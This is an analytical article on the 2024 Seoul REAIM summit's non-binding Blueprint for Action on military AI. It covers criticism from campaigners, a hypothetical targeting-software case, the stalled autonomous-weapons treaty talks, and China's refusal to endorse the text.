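# Criticism and assessments of the 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI

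## What the Seoul summit adopted and what Cho Tae-yul said it would do

Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. At the end of the Seoul summit, South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, presented the Blueprint for Action, a 20-paragraph document that 61 states endorsed. Endorsing it declares political support but creates no legal duty. Campaigners, think tanks and commentators have since argued over whether a non-binding text is worth having, what China's decision not to endorse it means, and whether gradually building shared standards has achieved anything.

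### REAIM and the Geneva talks

The Netherlands hosted the first summit, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), about 2,000 delegates came from governments, businesses, civil society, universities and think tanks. The governments agreed on a fairly general statement, the Call to Action, and the hosts announced a Global Commission to work on how to define and govern military AI. The mixed attendance is deliberate. Diplomats call a forum where officials sit alongside private participants "1.5-track". In Seoul, Korean companies showed their military AI products in the hotel lobby during the summit.

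The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an older forum than REAIM, is a UN treaty on particular kinds of weapon. It has 128 states parties, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Its members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, in a group of governmental experts. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, note that this group deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, while REAIM covers every military use of AI. They add that REAIM considers only voluntary measures, whereas the group had a mandate, running to 2026, to formulate elements of an "instrument", which many delegations hoped would be a treaty.

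The two forums also take decisions differently. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a few delegations can block agreement. Klare and Liang report that at its session of 26–30 August 2024, India, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed language they found too restrictive, and the group agreed on very little. At the Seoul summit, which opened ten days later, a state that disliked the text could decline to endorse it but could not block it. *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, says REAIM's founders wanted to widen the conversation beyond the narrower Geneva agenda.

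REAIM has a wider scope than the Geneva mandate, which concerns autonomous weapons systems. States have not agreed on a definition of these systems, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines them as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Their sensors match what they detect against a general "target profile", so the person who activated the weapon may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where. REAIM also covers decision-support systems, which analyse large amounts of data and suggest targets or actions to a human who formally decides, as well as logistics, intelligence, training and cyber operations.

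International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict that includes the Geneva Conventions, binds states whatever technology they use. In the ICRC's view, people, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Neither REAIM nor a deadlock in Geneva changes that. The argument over the Blueprint is about what states should add to existing law.

### Who came and who endorsed

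South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the Seoul summit, and the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it. The Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya sent their defence ministers and the United Kingdom sent a senior defence official, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session*. The United States and China attended. The organisers did not invite Russia, which was not invited in 2023 either, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024).

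South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states endorsed the summit's blueprint. The number that attended without endorsing it is less certain. Lee's Reuters report on the closing day, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, said that 96 nations had sent government representatives. Her later report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, put the number of governments that attended but did not back the text at "roughly 30". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* gives the figures as 96, 61 and 30, although 96 minus 61 is 35.

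The likeliest explanation is that the figures count different things. A Korea Herald story, which Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) carried, has 1,952 participants from 96 countries, and some of those countries may have had only academics or company staff in the room. The foreign ministry counted "over 90" states at the ministerial roundtable, and that fits with about 30 abstentions. But Lee's first report does speak of 96 governments, so the gap does not close entirely. If every endorsing state attended, between 30 and 35 governments were present and held back. (That first report also places the 2023 summit in Amsterdam. It met in The Hague, as Lee's later report has it.)

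### What is in the Blueprint

The text that REAIM (2024) published has a short preamble and three parts. The first part, paragraphs 1 to 6, covers the effect of AI on international peace and security. The endorsing states affirm that military AI should not undermine stability. The benefits they list include greater precision, better protection of civilians and easier verification of arms-control agreements, and the risks include biased data, design flaws, misuse, an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. In paragraph 4 they single out five uses for "particular policy attention": AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat operations, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. In paragraph 5, which has the most specific language in this part, they stress the need to keep AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass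 destruction and call it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Paragraphs 7 to 12 are about putting responsible use into practice. They begin with compliance with international law and the importance of national strategies, standards and legislation. Paragraph 9 is a list of six principles:

- AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
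- Their use must comply with national and international law.
- Humans remain responsible and accountable, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- Safeguards should reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those that come from bias.
- Humans should keep an "appropriate" involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force.
- The people who work with a system should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust its outputs.

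After the principles, the document lists possible measures, such as testing protocols and legal reviews. In paragraph 12, the states stress that work on responsible AI does not hamper research and innovation.

The last part, paragraphs 13 to 20, covers how states might govern military AI in future. Its main themes are a common understanding of the technology, discussions open to states at every stage of adopting it, help for developing countries to take part, and better handling of data. In paragraph 19 the states acknowledge other work under way, including the CCW talks and a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and stress that these efforts should complement one another. In the final paragraph they describe the undertaking as "a task of generations".

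### What kind of undertaking it is

The 20 paragraphs follow a sentence inviting "all stakeholders", companies and universities as well as states, to do what the paragraphs list. Each paragraph opens with a verb for what the endorser does. Five open with "recognize", four with "stress", two each with "affirm" and "acknowledge", and one each with "underscore", "emphasize", "note" and "encourage". In these 17 paragraphs, a state expresses a view or urges something on itself and others.

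The Blueprint makes commitments in the other three paragraphs. Paragraph 16 commits states to strengthening cooperation on building up knowledge and skills, and paragraph 20 commits them to continuing the dialogue. Paragraph 10 commits them only to "engaging in further discussions" and promoting dialogue on developing practical measures, though it contains the Blueprint's longest list of such measures: rigorous testing and evaluation, verification and accreditation, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training, and accountability frameworks. A government could therefore keep this commitment by attending meetings about testing protocols without ever adopting one.

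The stronger verb "must" appears twice, in paragraphs 7 and 9(b), both times about complying with law that already binds the states. The Blueprint never uses "shall", the usual verb of treaty obligations. It sets no deadline, requires no reports, and creates no body to check what states have done. The South Korean foreign ministry acknowledged this in its outcome statement, calling the Blueprint a "declarative document" that lays out a roadmap towards norms.

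The Blueprint is still more substantive than its predecessor, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). The *Call to Action* has 25 points, more than the Blueprint has paragraphs, but much of it is about learning, sharing good practice and continuing to talk, and it does not contain the word "weapon".

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) |
|---|---|---|
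| Weapons | No mention | AI-enabled weapons are one of five uses that deserve particular attention (paragraph 4) |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control is "especially crucial" (paragraph 5) |
| Law | International law in general | The UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law by name (paragraph 7) |
| Human role | Safeguards and human oversight (point 12) | Appropriate involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force (paragraph 9) |
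| Legal reviews | No mention | States encourage their development (paragraph 11) |
| Data | Governance mechanisms "from the early design phase" (point 10) | Further discussion of such mechanisms (paragraph 17) |

The last row runs against the trend. In 2023 the participants affirmed that proper data governance should exist from the start of a system's design, while in 2024 the states acknowledged a need to discuss it further. The wording on accountability changed in a similar way. The supporters of the Call to Action said they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions. The Blueprint's principle that responsibility can "never" pass to machines is more emphatic, but it is phrased as a statement of fact and doesn't include a promise to work toward it.

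Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the 2023 summit had been about shared understanding and that "now we are getting more towards action". Lee reports that he gave three examples, which were the kind of risk assessments states should make, conditions such as human control, and ways to build confidence between states. The Blueprint does cover human control and confidence-building. He was generous about risk assessment, because the text has little more than a line in the preamble that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", and nothing on how. South Korean officials were more modest. According to Lee's first report, they said that much of the ground was the same as in the American declaration. They thought Seoul added a discussion that no single country would dominate.

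### The standard Cho set

In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) gave the summit three aims, which he called the three A's of assessment, application and anchoring governance. They correspond closely to the three parts of the Blueprint, so his speech is a fair guide to what the hosts wanted the Blueprint to achieve.

Cho said assessment meant reaching a balanced understanding of AI's effects on international security, so that states could establish "minimum guardrails" against devastating consequences. He gave three examples of such guardrails: AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, undermine international peace and security, or threaten human civilization. The Blueprint includes counterparts to the first two, with softer verbs, but not to the third.

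Cho was more concrete about application. He said states should break down what "responsible" means and begin turning principles into actions, and he named legal reviews, safeguards against misuse, and mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. This last item is the most demanding in either of his speeches. The Blueprint mentions autonomous weapons only in paragraph 19, in the titles of a UN resolution and of the Geneva experts' group, and its closest equivalent to Cho's mechanism is the principle of appropriate human involvement in paragraph 9. Cho said that the discussions would include such measures and would lay the foundation for norms. He did not say that the summit would adopt a mechanism, so he broke no promise, but that work would still have to be finished later.

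The third aim, anchoring governance, was to find a framework that would hold the guardrails and the actions in place. Cho wanted it to be "agile" because the technology moves quickly, and he thought states could not build it alone. He said the Geneva Conventions, then 75 years old, had come only after world wars that claimed countless lives, and that this time states should develop the norms before it was too late. He cited the Conventions as an example of common purpose, but because they are also binding treaties, a listener could reasonably have expected something firmer than the document states endorsed the next day.

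At the close of the summit, Cho Tae-yul emphasized the work that would follow it. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (Cho, 2024), he called the Blueprint "our foundation", on which states "must now build", and said they had to translate principles into concrete actions and develop measures to implement them. He expected recommendations from the Global Commission the following year, and South Korean officials planned to take the subject to the UN General Assembly that October. Cho said that what states would build with the Blueprint depended on "the level of our commitment". By that standard, the summit should be judged more by what governments did after September 2024 than by the wording they agreed on.

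Cho Tae-yul had little time to follow through on the summit, as he left office on 18 July 2025, ten months after it and shortly after a change of president. Cho Hyun, also a career diplomat, succeeded him the next day, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

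## The objection that the Blueprint binds no one and forbids nothing

The harshest criticism of the Seoul outcome came from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of over 250 civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The coalition objects mainly to the kind of document diplomats chose, more than to how they drafted it. Rights groups made a similar criticism in 2023, when they dismissed the results of the summit in The Hague as "feeble" window dressing, according to Gizmodo.

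### What the campaigners argued, and when

The best-known critique is Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024). The coalition published it shortly before the Seoul summit opened, so it is a prediction rather than a judgement of the Blueprint. The coalition complained that the Call to Action and the American declaration fell "woefully short" of calling for new law on autonomous weapons, and it expected little better from Seoul. It wanted states to deal with unacceptable uses of AI through binding prohibitions and regulations.

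The coalition also thought that states were avoiding an obvious question about how militaries already used AI. Israel had reportedly used decision-support systems in Gaza that suggested people to strike, and the United States had used such systems in Iraq and Syria to identify military objects. In Stop Killer Robots' *CCW GGE Meeting, 26-30 August 2024* (2024), a statement to the Geneva experts' group, the coalition cited reports that human approval of the suggestions in Gaza had been minimal, and asked governments that hoped to shape norms at REAIM whether this direction of practice was responsible or acceptable. In the pre-summit critique, it also asked what the criteria for "responsible" use were, and said the discussions had little point if states could not address these questions.

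The coalition also argued that the summit's exhibition of military AI, and the presence of companies that build such systems, put the concerns of the military, defence and technology industries first. It warned states not to "get distracted" from the UN General Assembly, where a small minority cannot block progress and where the coalition wanted a resolution to open treaty negotiations that autumn.

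Reactions in the days after the summit were milder but raised the same points. The Japan Times (2024) reported on 11 September that experts saw no guarantee that the endorsing states would follow a non-binding text, given the military advantages of AI. The newspaper listed Russia among the countries that refused to back the text, although the organisers had not invited Russia. Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), published on 12 September, includes a comment by Alexi Drew, a technology policy adviser at the ICRC, that experts at the summit were measuring progress in years while companies just outside the doors were "actively selling the very systems" that need regulation.

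Stop Killer Robots soon returned to the subject of a treaty. Its October 2024 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, *79th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, does not mention REAIM. In a press release at the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, the coalition objected that neither the 2023 document nor the 2024 Blueprint contained binding rules or even a statement that new legal safeguards were necessary (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, said that the "unenforceable guidelines" she expected from the summit were not enough.

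Other groups mostly argued for a treaty without discussing the Blueprint. In May 2025, after officials from 96 countries attended the General Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2025) urged states to commit to opening negotiations that year. Asia Business Daily reported that Peace Momo, a peace organisation in South Korea, had announced an international seminar on the "weaponization" of AI.

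Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, made a more philosophical version of the objection three months after the summit, in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024). She welcomed forums such as REAIM and called them urgent, but argued that "responsible" military AI will remain an illusion unless states are willing to forgo systems whose risks exceed their benefits. She doubted they would be. Military software needs frequent updates, which for drones means every six to twelve weeks by one estimate. Each substantial update can compromise something that worked before, and testing takes time that armies at war don't want to spend. Venture capital investors have also brought in a culture of quick releases and risky bets. In her view, regulators end up managing the risks of systems that are already in use.

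### What the wording rules out

The campaigners are right that the Blueprint contains no prohibition of its own. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) compared five international texts on military AI for SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. The only red lines or similar principles they listed for the Blueprint were compliance with international and national law. The verb "prevent" appears twice in REAIM's published text, in paragraph 5 on the spread of weapons of mass destruction and in paragraph 6 on "irresponsible actors" who might acquire military AI. Neither passage names anything that the endorsing states' own armed forces should stop doing with conventional weapons. The Blueprint also has no provision for withholding a system that fails its tests, although Schwarz had called for a willingness to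 do so.

Paragraph 5, where states call human control over nuclear decisions crucial, comes closest to a red line. It covers work critical to "informing" those decisions as well as to carrying them out, so it applies to at least some of the warning and intelligence work before a launch order as well as to the order itself. It also omits the word "appropriate", which the Blueprint puts before "human control" elsewhere.

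However, Su and colleagues trace this wording to a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022 to a review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In that paper the three governments said that they "will maintain" human control. In Seoul they agreed only that maintaining it is crucial, so for them paragraph 5 is weaker than their earlier promise. But the Blueprint won wider support for the principle. The United States had dropped similar language from its own declaration during 2023, after consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed much more discussion, and a year later over 60 states accepted it. Of these states, only the original three and Pakistan have nuclear weapons to control.

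Paragraph 9(e), the important provision for conventional weapons, is weaker than it first appears. States acknowledge a need for "appropriate human involvement", but where force is concerned they mention only "appropriate measures" that "relate to" human judgement and control. This wording does not require humans to control the use of force, and each state can decide for itself which measures are appropriate. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which is also vague but at least implies that some kinds of control are inadequate.

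In paragraph 11, states encourage the development of "effective legal review procedures". Many of them already have a stricter duty. As Manoj Harjani explained in the RSIS commentary, Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges countries to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. For parties to the Protocol, encouragement adds nothing to that obligation. But Harjani added that few countries have the capacity for such reviews, that the Protocol does not define how to do them, and that general-purpose software is much harder to review than a missile. Although paragraph 11 is non-binding, it has a small but real use because it is not limited to weapons, so a government could cite it as a reason to review targeting software that its lawyers might not otherwise review.

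The campaigners' best evidence is paragraph 12, which says that work on responsible AI does not hamper research, development, experimentation or innovation. A ban on developing a type of weapon would hamper these activities, so it is hard to see how one could follow from this paragraph. A ban on using a weapon would fit better, because the paragraph does not mention deployment or use. The paragraph also suits the companies that exhibited in Seoul, but governments that want these systems have the same interest in it, so its presence doesn't show that industry shaped the text.

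States left one of the two questions from Stop Killer Robots unanswered. The Blueprint names no conflict, army or reported use, so it does not address whether practice in Gaza was acceptable. The six principles in paragraph 9 at least partly answer the other question, about the criteria for responsible use, though how much they demand is easier to see in a concrete case.

### One targeting system under different rules

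Suppose an army uses software that scores people from phone records and location data. For each of the highest-scoring people, an officer sees a name, a score and a location, and has thirty seconds to approve a strike. This hypothetical case resembles the reports from Gaza that the campaigners cite.

The Blueprint clearly covers the system, since paragraph 4 lists decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention. Paragraphs 7 and 9(b) require the army to comply with humanitarian law, which includes distinguishing fighters from civilians and weighing the expected civilian harm. The strikes could well be unlawful under that law. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide upon or execute an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful, and a score viewed for thirty seconds is a poor basis for that judgment. But these obligations come from existing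 law and would apply even if the Seoul summit had not taken place.

Under paragraph 9(c) of the Blueprint, the officer remains accountable. Under 9(e), the officer's approval is a form of human involvement, and the paragraph sets no minimum time or information for that involvement to be appropriate. Paragraph 9(f) is the hardest for this army to satisfy, because it says relevant personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" the outputs, and an officer who sees only a score can't explain it. A critic inside the defence ministry could use that principle to demand changes, but the army could reply that its analysts understand the model well enough. The Blueprint creates no body that could settle the argument, so the system could stay in service.

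A treaty might not stop it either. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) defines autonomous weapons by their reliance on sensor inputs rather than human ones. In this case a human approves each strike, so on a literal reading the software is not an autonomous weapon. Klare and Liang reported that in August 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude by 2026 a binding prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. That prohibition would have the same gap, because the army would say it has oversight. Treaty drafters could close the gap by specifying that approval without time or information to judge does not count as control. The army would then have to slow the process down and show the officer the evidence, or stop using the system.

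Some campaigners want a broader rule. In their February 2026 release, Stop Killer Robots called any weapon or military tool unacceptable if it "reduces a person to a data point for killing", and wanted the systems discussed at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons. In their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025), Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand had asked for a new instrument covering both military uses of AI and autonomy in weapons. Under a rule that broad, the army would have to withdraw the software however long the officer had to decide, though it could perhaps keep a version that only identifies military equipment. The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, but it does not say that commanders should avoid decision-support tools.

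The campaigners' best-known demand would not clearly have covered Gaza, their most powerful example. Their case is stronger for the broader ban, but that has the least diplomatic support. Even the broader ban would bind only the states that joined, and Israel has endorsed neither the REAIM texts nor the American declaration. A precise prohibition would, however, let an outside lawyer establish a violation from how the system works, without first having to argue over what "appropriate" means.

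Cho's aim at the opening of the summit was to have mechanisms that stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight. This falls somewhere in between, going further than paragraph 9(e) because an engineer or an inspector can look for a mechanism. But it covers only autonomous weapons and also relies on the word "appropriate", so the thirty-second officer would probably satisfy it. Minor's demand sounds similar, but she wanted states to outlaw machines making life-or-death decisions.

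### Whether policy constrains armies better than law

Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who wrote the Carnegie Council article, questioned the assumption that governance must mean regulation. She argued from the experience of drone warfare that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may do more in practice to maintain ethical limits. Military AI governance might therefore be more a matter of policy than of law, and training would be a fundamental part of it.

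This argument has considerable merit. The officer in the example probably doesn't consult a treaty before approving a strike. A rule of engagement requiring two independent sources for each name, and training in when to reject the software's suggestion, would change the outcome more directly than a general ban on insufficient control. A ministry can also revise such rules as the software changes, which matters if it changes as often as Schwarz says.

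But the argument supports rules of engagement better than it supports the Blueprint. Rules of engagement are orders, and a commander can punish a soldier who ignores them. The Blueprint has no such force inside any army. In paragraph 8, states stress the importance of national policies and standards but don't commit to writing any, and a government that does adopt one can withdraw it without anyone's permission. Rosen did not claim otherwise. She described the principles as the "lowest common denominator" and wanted states to publish their policies, declassify their procedures for using AI in decisions on force, and make regular legal reviews mandatory. Her argument also doesn't count against a treaty, since states often carry out treaty obligations through these same military rules.

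### Whether a treaty was on offer

A more practical defence of the Blueprint is that it did not take the place of anything better. Harjani wrote in January 2025 that a binding agreement might not come soon, "if at all", and that managing the risks might therefore depend on the norms that processes like REAIM can establish.

The campaigners could point to wide support for a treaty in 2024. By their count, which Klare and Liang cite, 47 of the 58 submissions from states or groups of states to Guterres's report favoured some prohibition or regulation of autonomous weapons. China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were opposed or undecided. That autumn the General Assembly agreed to informal talks in New York but did not open negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, in *CCW Annual Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 13-15 November 2024* (2024), blamed a small number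 of states, most of them with an interest in developing such weapons, for weakening the resolution, and did not blame REAIM.

The clearest test came at the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, when the mandate of its group of experts ran out. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States instead proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported.

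Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final night of talks. A majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. This became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning the draft wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of his details come from corridor talk, but the news reports agree that states have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument whose legal force they have not decided. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament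 chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. Guterres had missed his 2026 goal, and the ICRC said it regretted the outcome.

Defenders of the Blueprint can fairly argue that no treaty including Russia was possible in Seoul in 2024, since Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate" two years later. There is also little evidence that REAIM distracted anyone from pursuing a treaty. The Geneva session of August 2024 had stalled before the summit opened, and a large majority still wanted a treaty two years after the summit.

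The same week also gives campaigners some support, because enough governments were willing to negotiate a treaty and the obstacle was the consensus rule. Those governments could still negotiate one in the General Assembly or on their own. The major military powers would not be part of it, but China, Russia and Israel are not part of the Blueprint either, and its supporters don't think it should be discarded for that reason. The American offer also lends some weight to the fear that voluntary guidance can become an alternative to law. The United States had endorsed non-binding principles in Seoul, and in Geneva it proposed five more years of work on non-binding guidelines while most other states were asking for a treaty.

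## China's refusal to endorse

Several news outlets treated the fact that China had not endorsed the Blueprint as the main news from Seoul. China had changed course, having endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague 19 months earlier, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024).

### What China did and said in Seoul

China sent a delegation to the summit, led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. He told the summit that the major powers in particular should use military AI prudently, respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race, according to *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Experts from Tsinghua University in Beijing held their own session on military AI, with participants from a UN research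 institute and the American AI company Anthropic.

The next day, a reporter from Dragon TV, a Chinese broadcaster, noted that China had attended the summit and asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao cited the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which Xi Jinping had put forward in October 2023, and listed five Chinese principles that she said other parties had "well recognized", but she did not mention the Blueprint. Fox News (2024) described her as "pressed for details", but the reporter had not asked why China held back. Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the matter, but it also gave no reason for the decision.

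The five principles are prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained them more fully in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, a submission to the UN in April 2025. Much of the submission overlaps with the Blueprint, including compliance with humanitarian law, human responsibility, risk assessment, training and a promise not to hinder innovation. Its wording on weapons is firmer. It says that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control", while the Blueprint calls only for appropriate measures that relate to human control. However, China does not specify which systems are relevant.

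China also asked that countries, "especially those major countries", refrain from seeking absolute military advantage through AI, a request the Blueprint does not make. The quoted phrase probably refers to the United States. China also wanted the UN to play its "due role", whereas the Blueprint lists UN work as one of several efforts that should complement each other.

### The explanations that analysts offered

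Analysts have had to infer China's reasons. A good explanation has to account for both its endorsement in 2023 and its refusal in 2024, but most explain only the refusal.

Woojoo Hong of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gave rivalry with the United States as the main reason for China's refusal. Hong reported that "some observers" suspected Beijing of wanting to bring AI into its armed forces as quickly as possible, and argued that American restrictions on advanced chips made it wary of any framework that might slow it further. This motive is plausible, but Hong cited no Chinese source for it. The United States endorsed despite having the same competitive reasons to hold back. China had also endorsed the earlier Call to Action four months after the United States introduced sweeping chip controls in October 2022.

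Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Fox News that China is always wary of international agreements it has not helped to design, and that it sees them as attempts to limit its military use of AI. He offered no evidence about Seoul in particular. The Blueprint also contained few constraints, and Klare and Liang called its proposals "relatively unrestrictive". But it does deal with weapons and nuclear decisions, which the earlier Call to Action does not mention, so a cautious government might have accepted the Call to Action but declined to endorse the Blueprint.

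The closest thing to a Chinese account of an objection to the wording concerns the text from the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, where China again attended without endorsing. Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily wrote afterward that China doubted vague formulas such as "responsible use". Jin also thought that the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had developed the technology early, that it could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to catch up. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, an article in the newsletter Geopolitechs, summarizes Jin's piece in English. Jin is a journalist and was not announcing policy, and this reasoning may not apply to Seoul. The complaint about "responsible" is also hard to reconcile with Chinese diplomats' own frequent use of the word. *CISS Experts Attend the Second REAIM Summit*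 (2024), an account of the Seoul trip by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, promotes unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts and does not mention the Blueprint.

In her Carnegie Council article, Rosen also saw a dispute over what "responsible AI" means. She suggested that democracies take a more values-driven approach than authoritarian governments to preventing harm to individuals and society. That may be true of how governments behave, but the difference is hard to find in the texts, since China's submission to the UN calls for respect for human dignity and human rights.

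Hong also suggested that China prefers UN-led frameworks to those it thinks the West dominates, and this explanation has the best documentary support. China presented a position paper on military AI at a review conference of the CCW, according to *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* in the South China Morning Post. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. In November 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea took the main ideas of REAIM to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which approved their resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The UN record does not list China among the countries that opposed it or abstained. A year later, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against a similar resolution, according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of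 AI*, and China was again not among the opponents.

REAIM was not a UN process in either 2023 or 2024, so a preference for the UN cannot fully explain China's refusal. By the time of the Seoul summit, China also had its own governance initiative to promote, and Hong reports that its delegation raised this at the ministerial roundtable. The most likely explanation is that China accepted most of the principles but did not want to endorse a more detailed text from a process that others ran. This combines Hong's point about forums with Herman's about authorship, but it is still a guess.

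### Did China refuse to ban AI control of nuclear weapons?

The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) is wrong, because the Blueprint contains no ban. The article itself, from the news agency AFP, describes a non-binding declaration and quotes a phrase about maintaining human control. Only one of the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs deals with nuclear weapons, so China could have declined to endorse it for reasons unrelated to them.

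There was some basis for suspicion, however. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, published on the day of the endorsement, noted that the White House had already said China refused to commit to limits. But about two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. China's state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed the statement in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), reporting that the leaders wanted human control "instead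 of AI" over the decision.

According to the American readout, the two leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Within ten weeks of the Seoul summit, Xi had therefore accepted both the nuclear principle and the word "responsible", which supposedly divides China from the endorsing states.

The Lima statement, however, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while paragraph 5 of the Blueprint also covers work that informs that decision. China may have objected to this wider scope. That would be consistent with its abstention in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that carry warnings and orders. In RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani write that China's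 reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. But the United States, the United Kingdom and France had all endorsed paragraph 5 and still voted against the resolution. If China is reluctant to let other states set rules for its nuclear command systems, it is not unusual among nuclear powers.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

In September 2026, Xi visited President Donald Trump in Washington. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the line "AI must be kept under human control" from the Chinese readout of their meeting. The American readout announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Lonergan points out that these arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification. She thinks they make more sense as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy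 between rivals and the risk of accidental escalation.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On its face, this agreement goes well beyond the one in Lima because it also covers conventional weapons.

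Bessent described the agreement in three ways in one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. An air strike on a single house involves a military decision but may not count as a major operation, so an army could automate it under the last version but not under the first. All three versions require only that a human be involved, which an officer could satisfy by approving each strike after thirty seconds.

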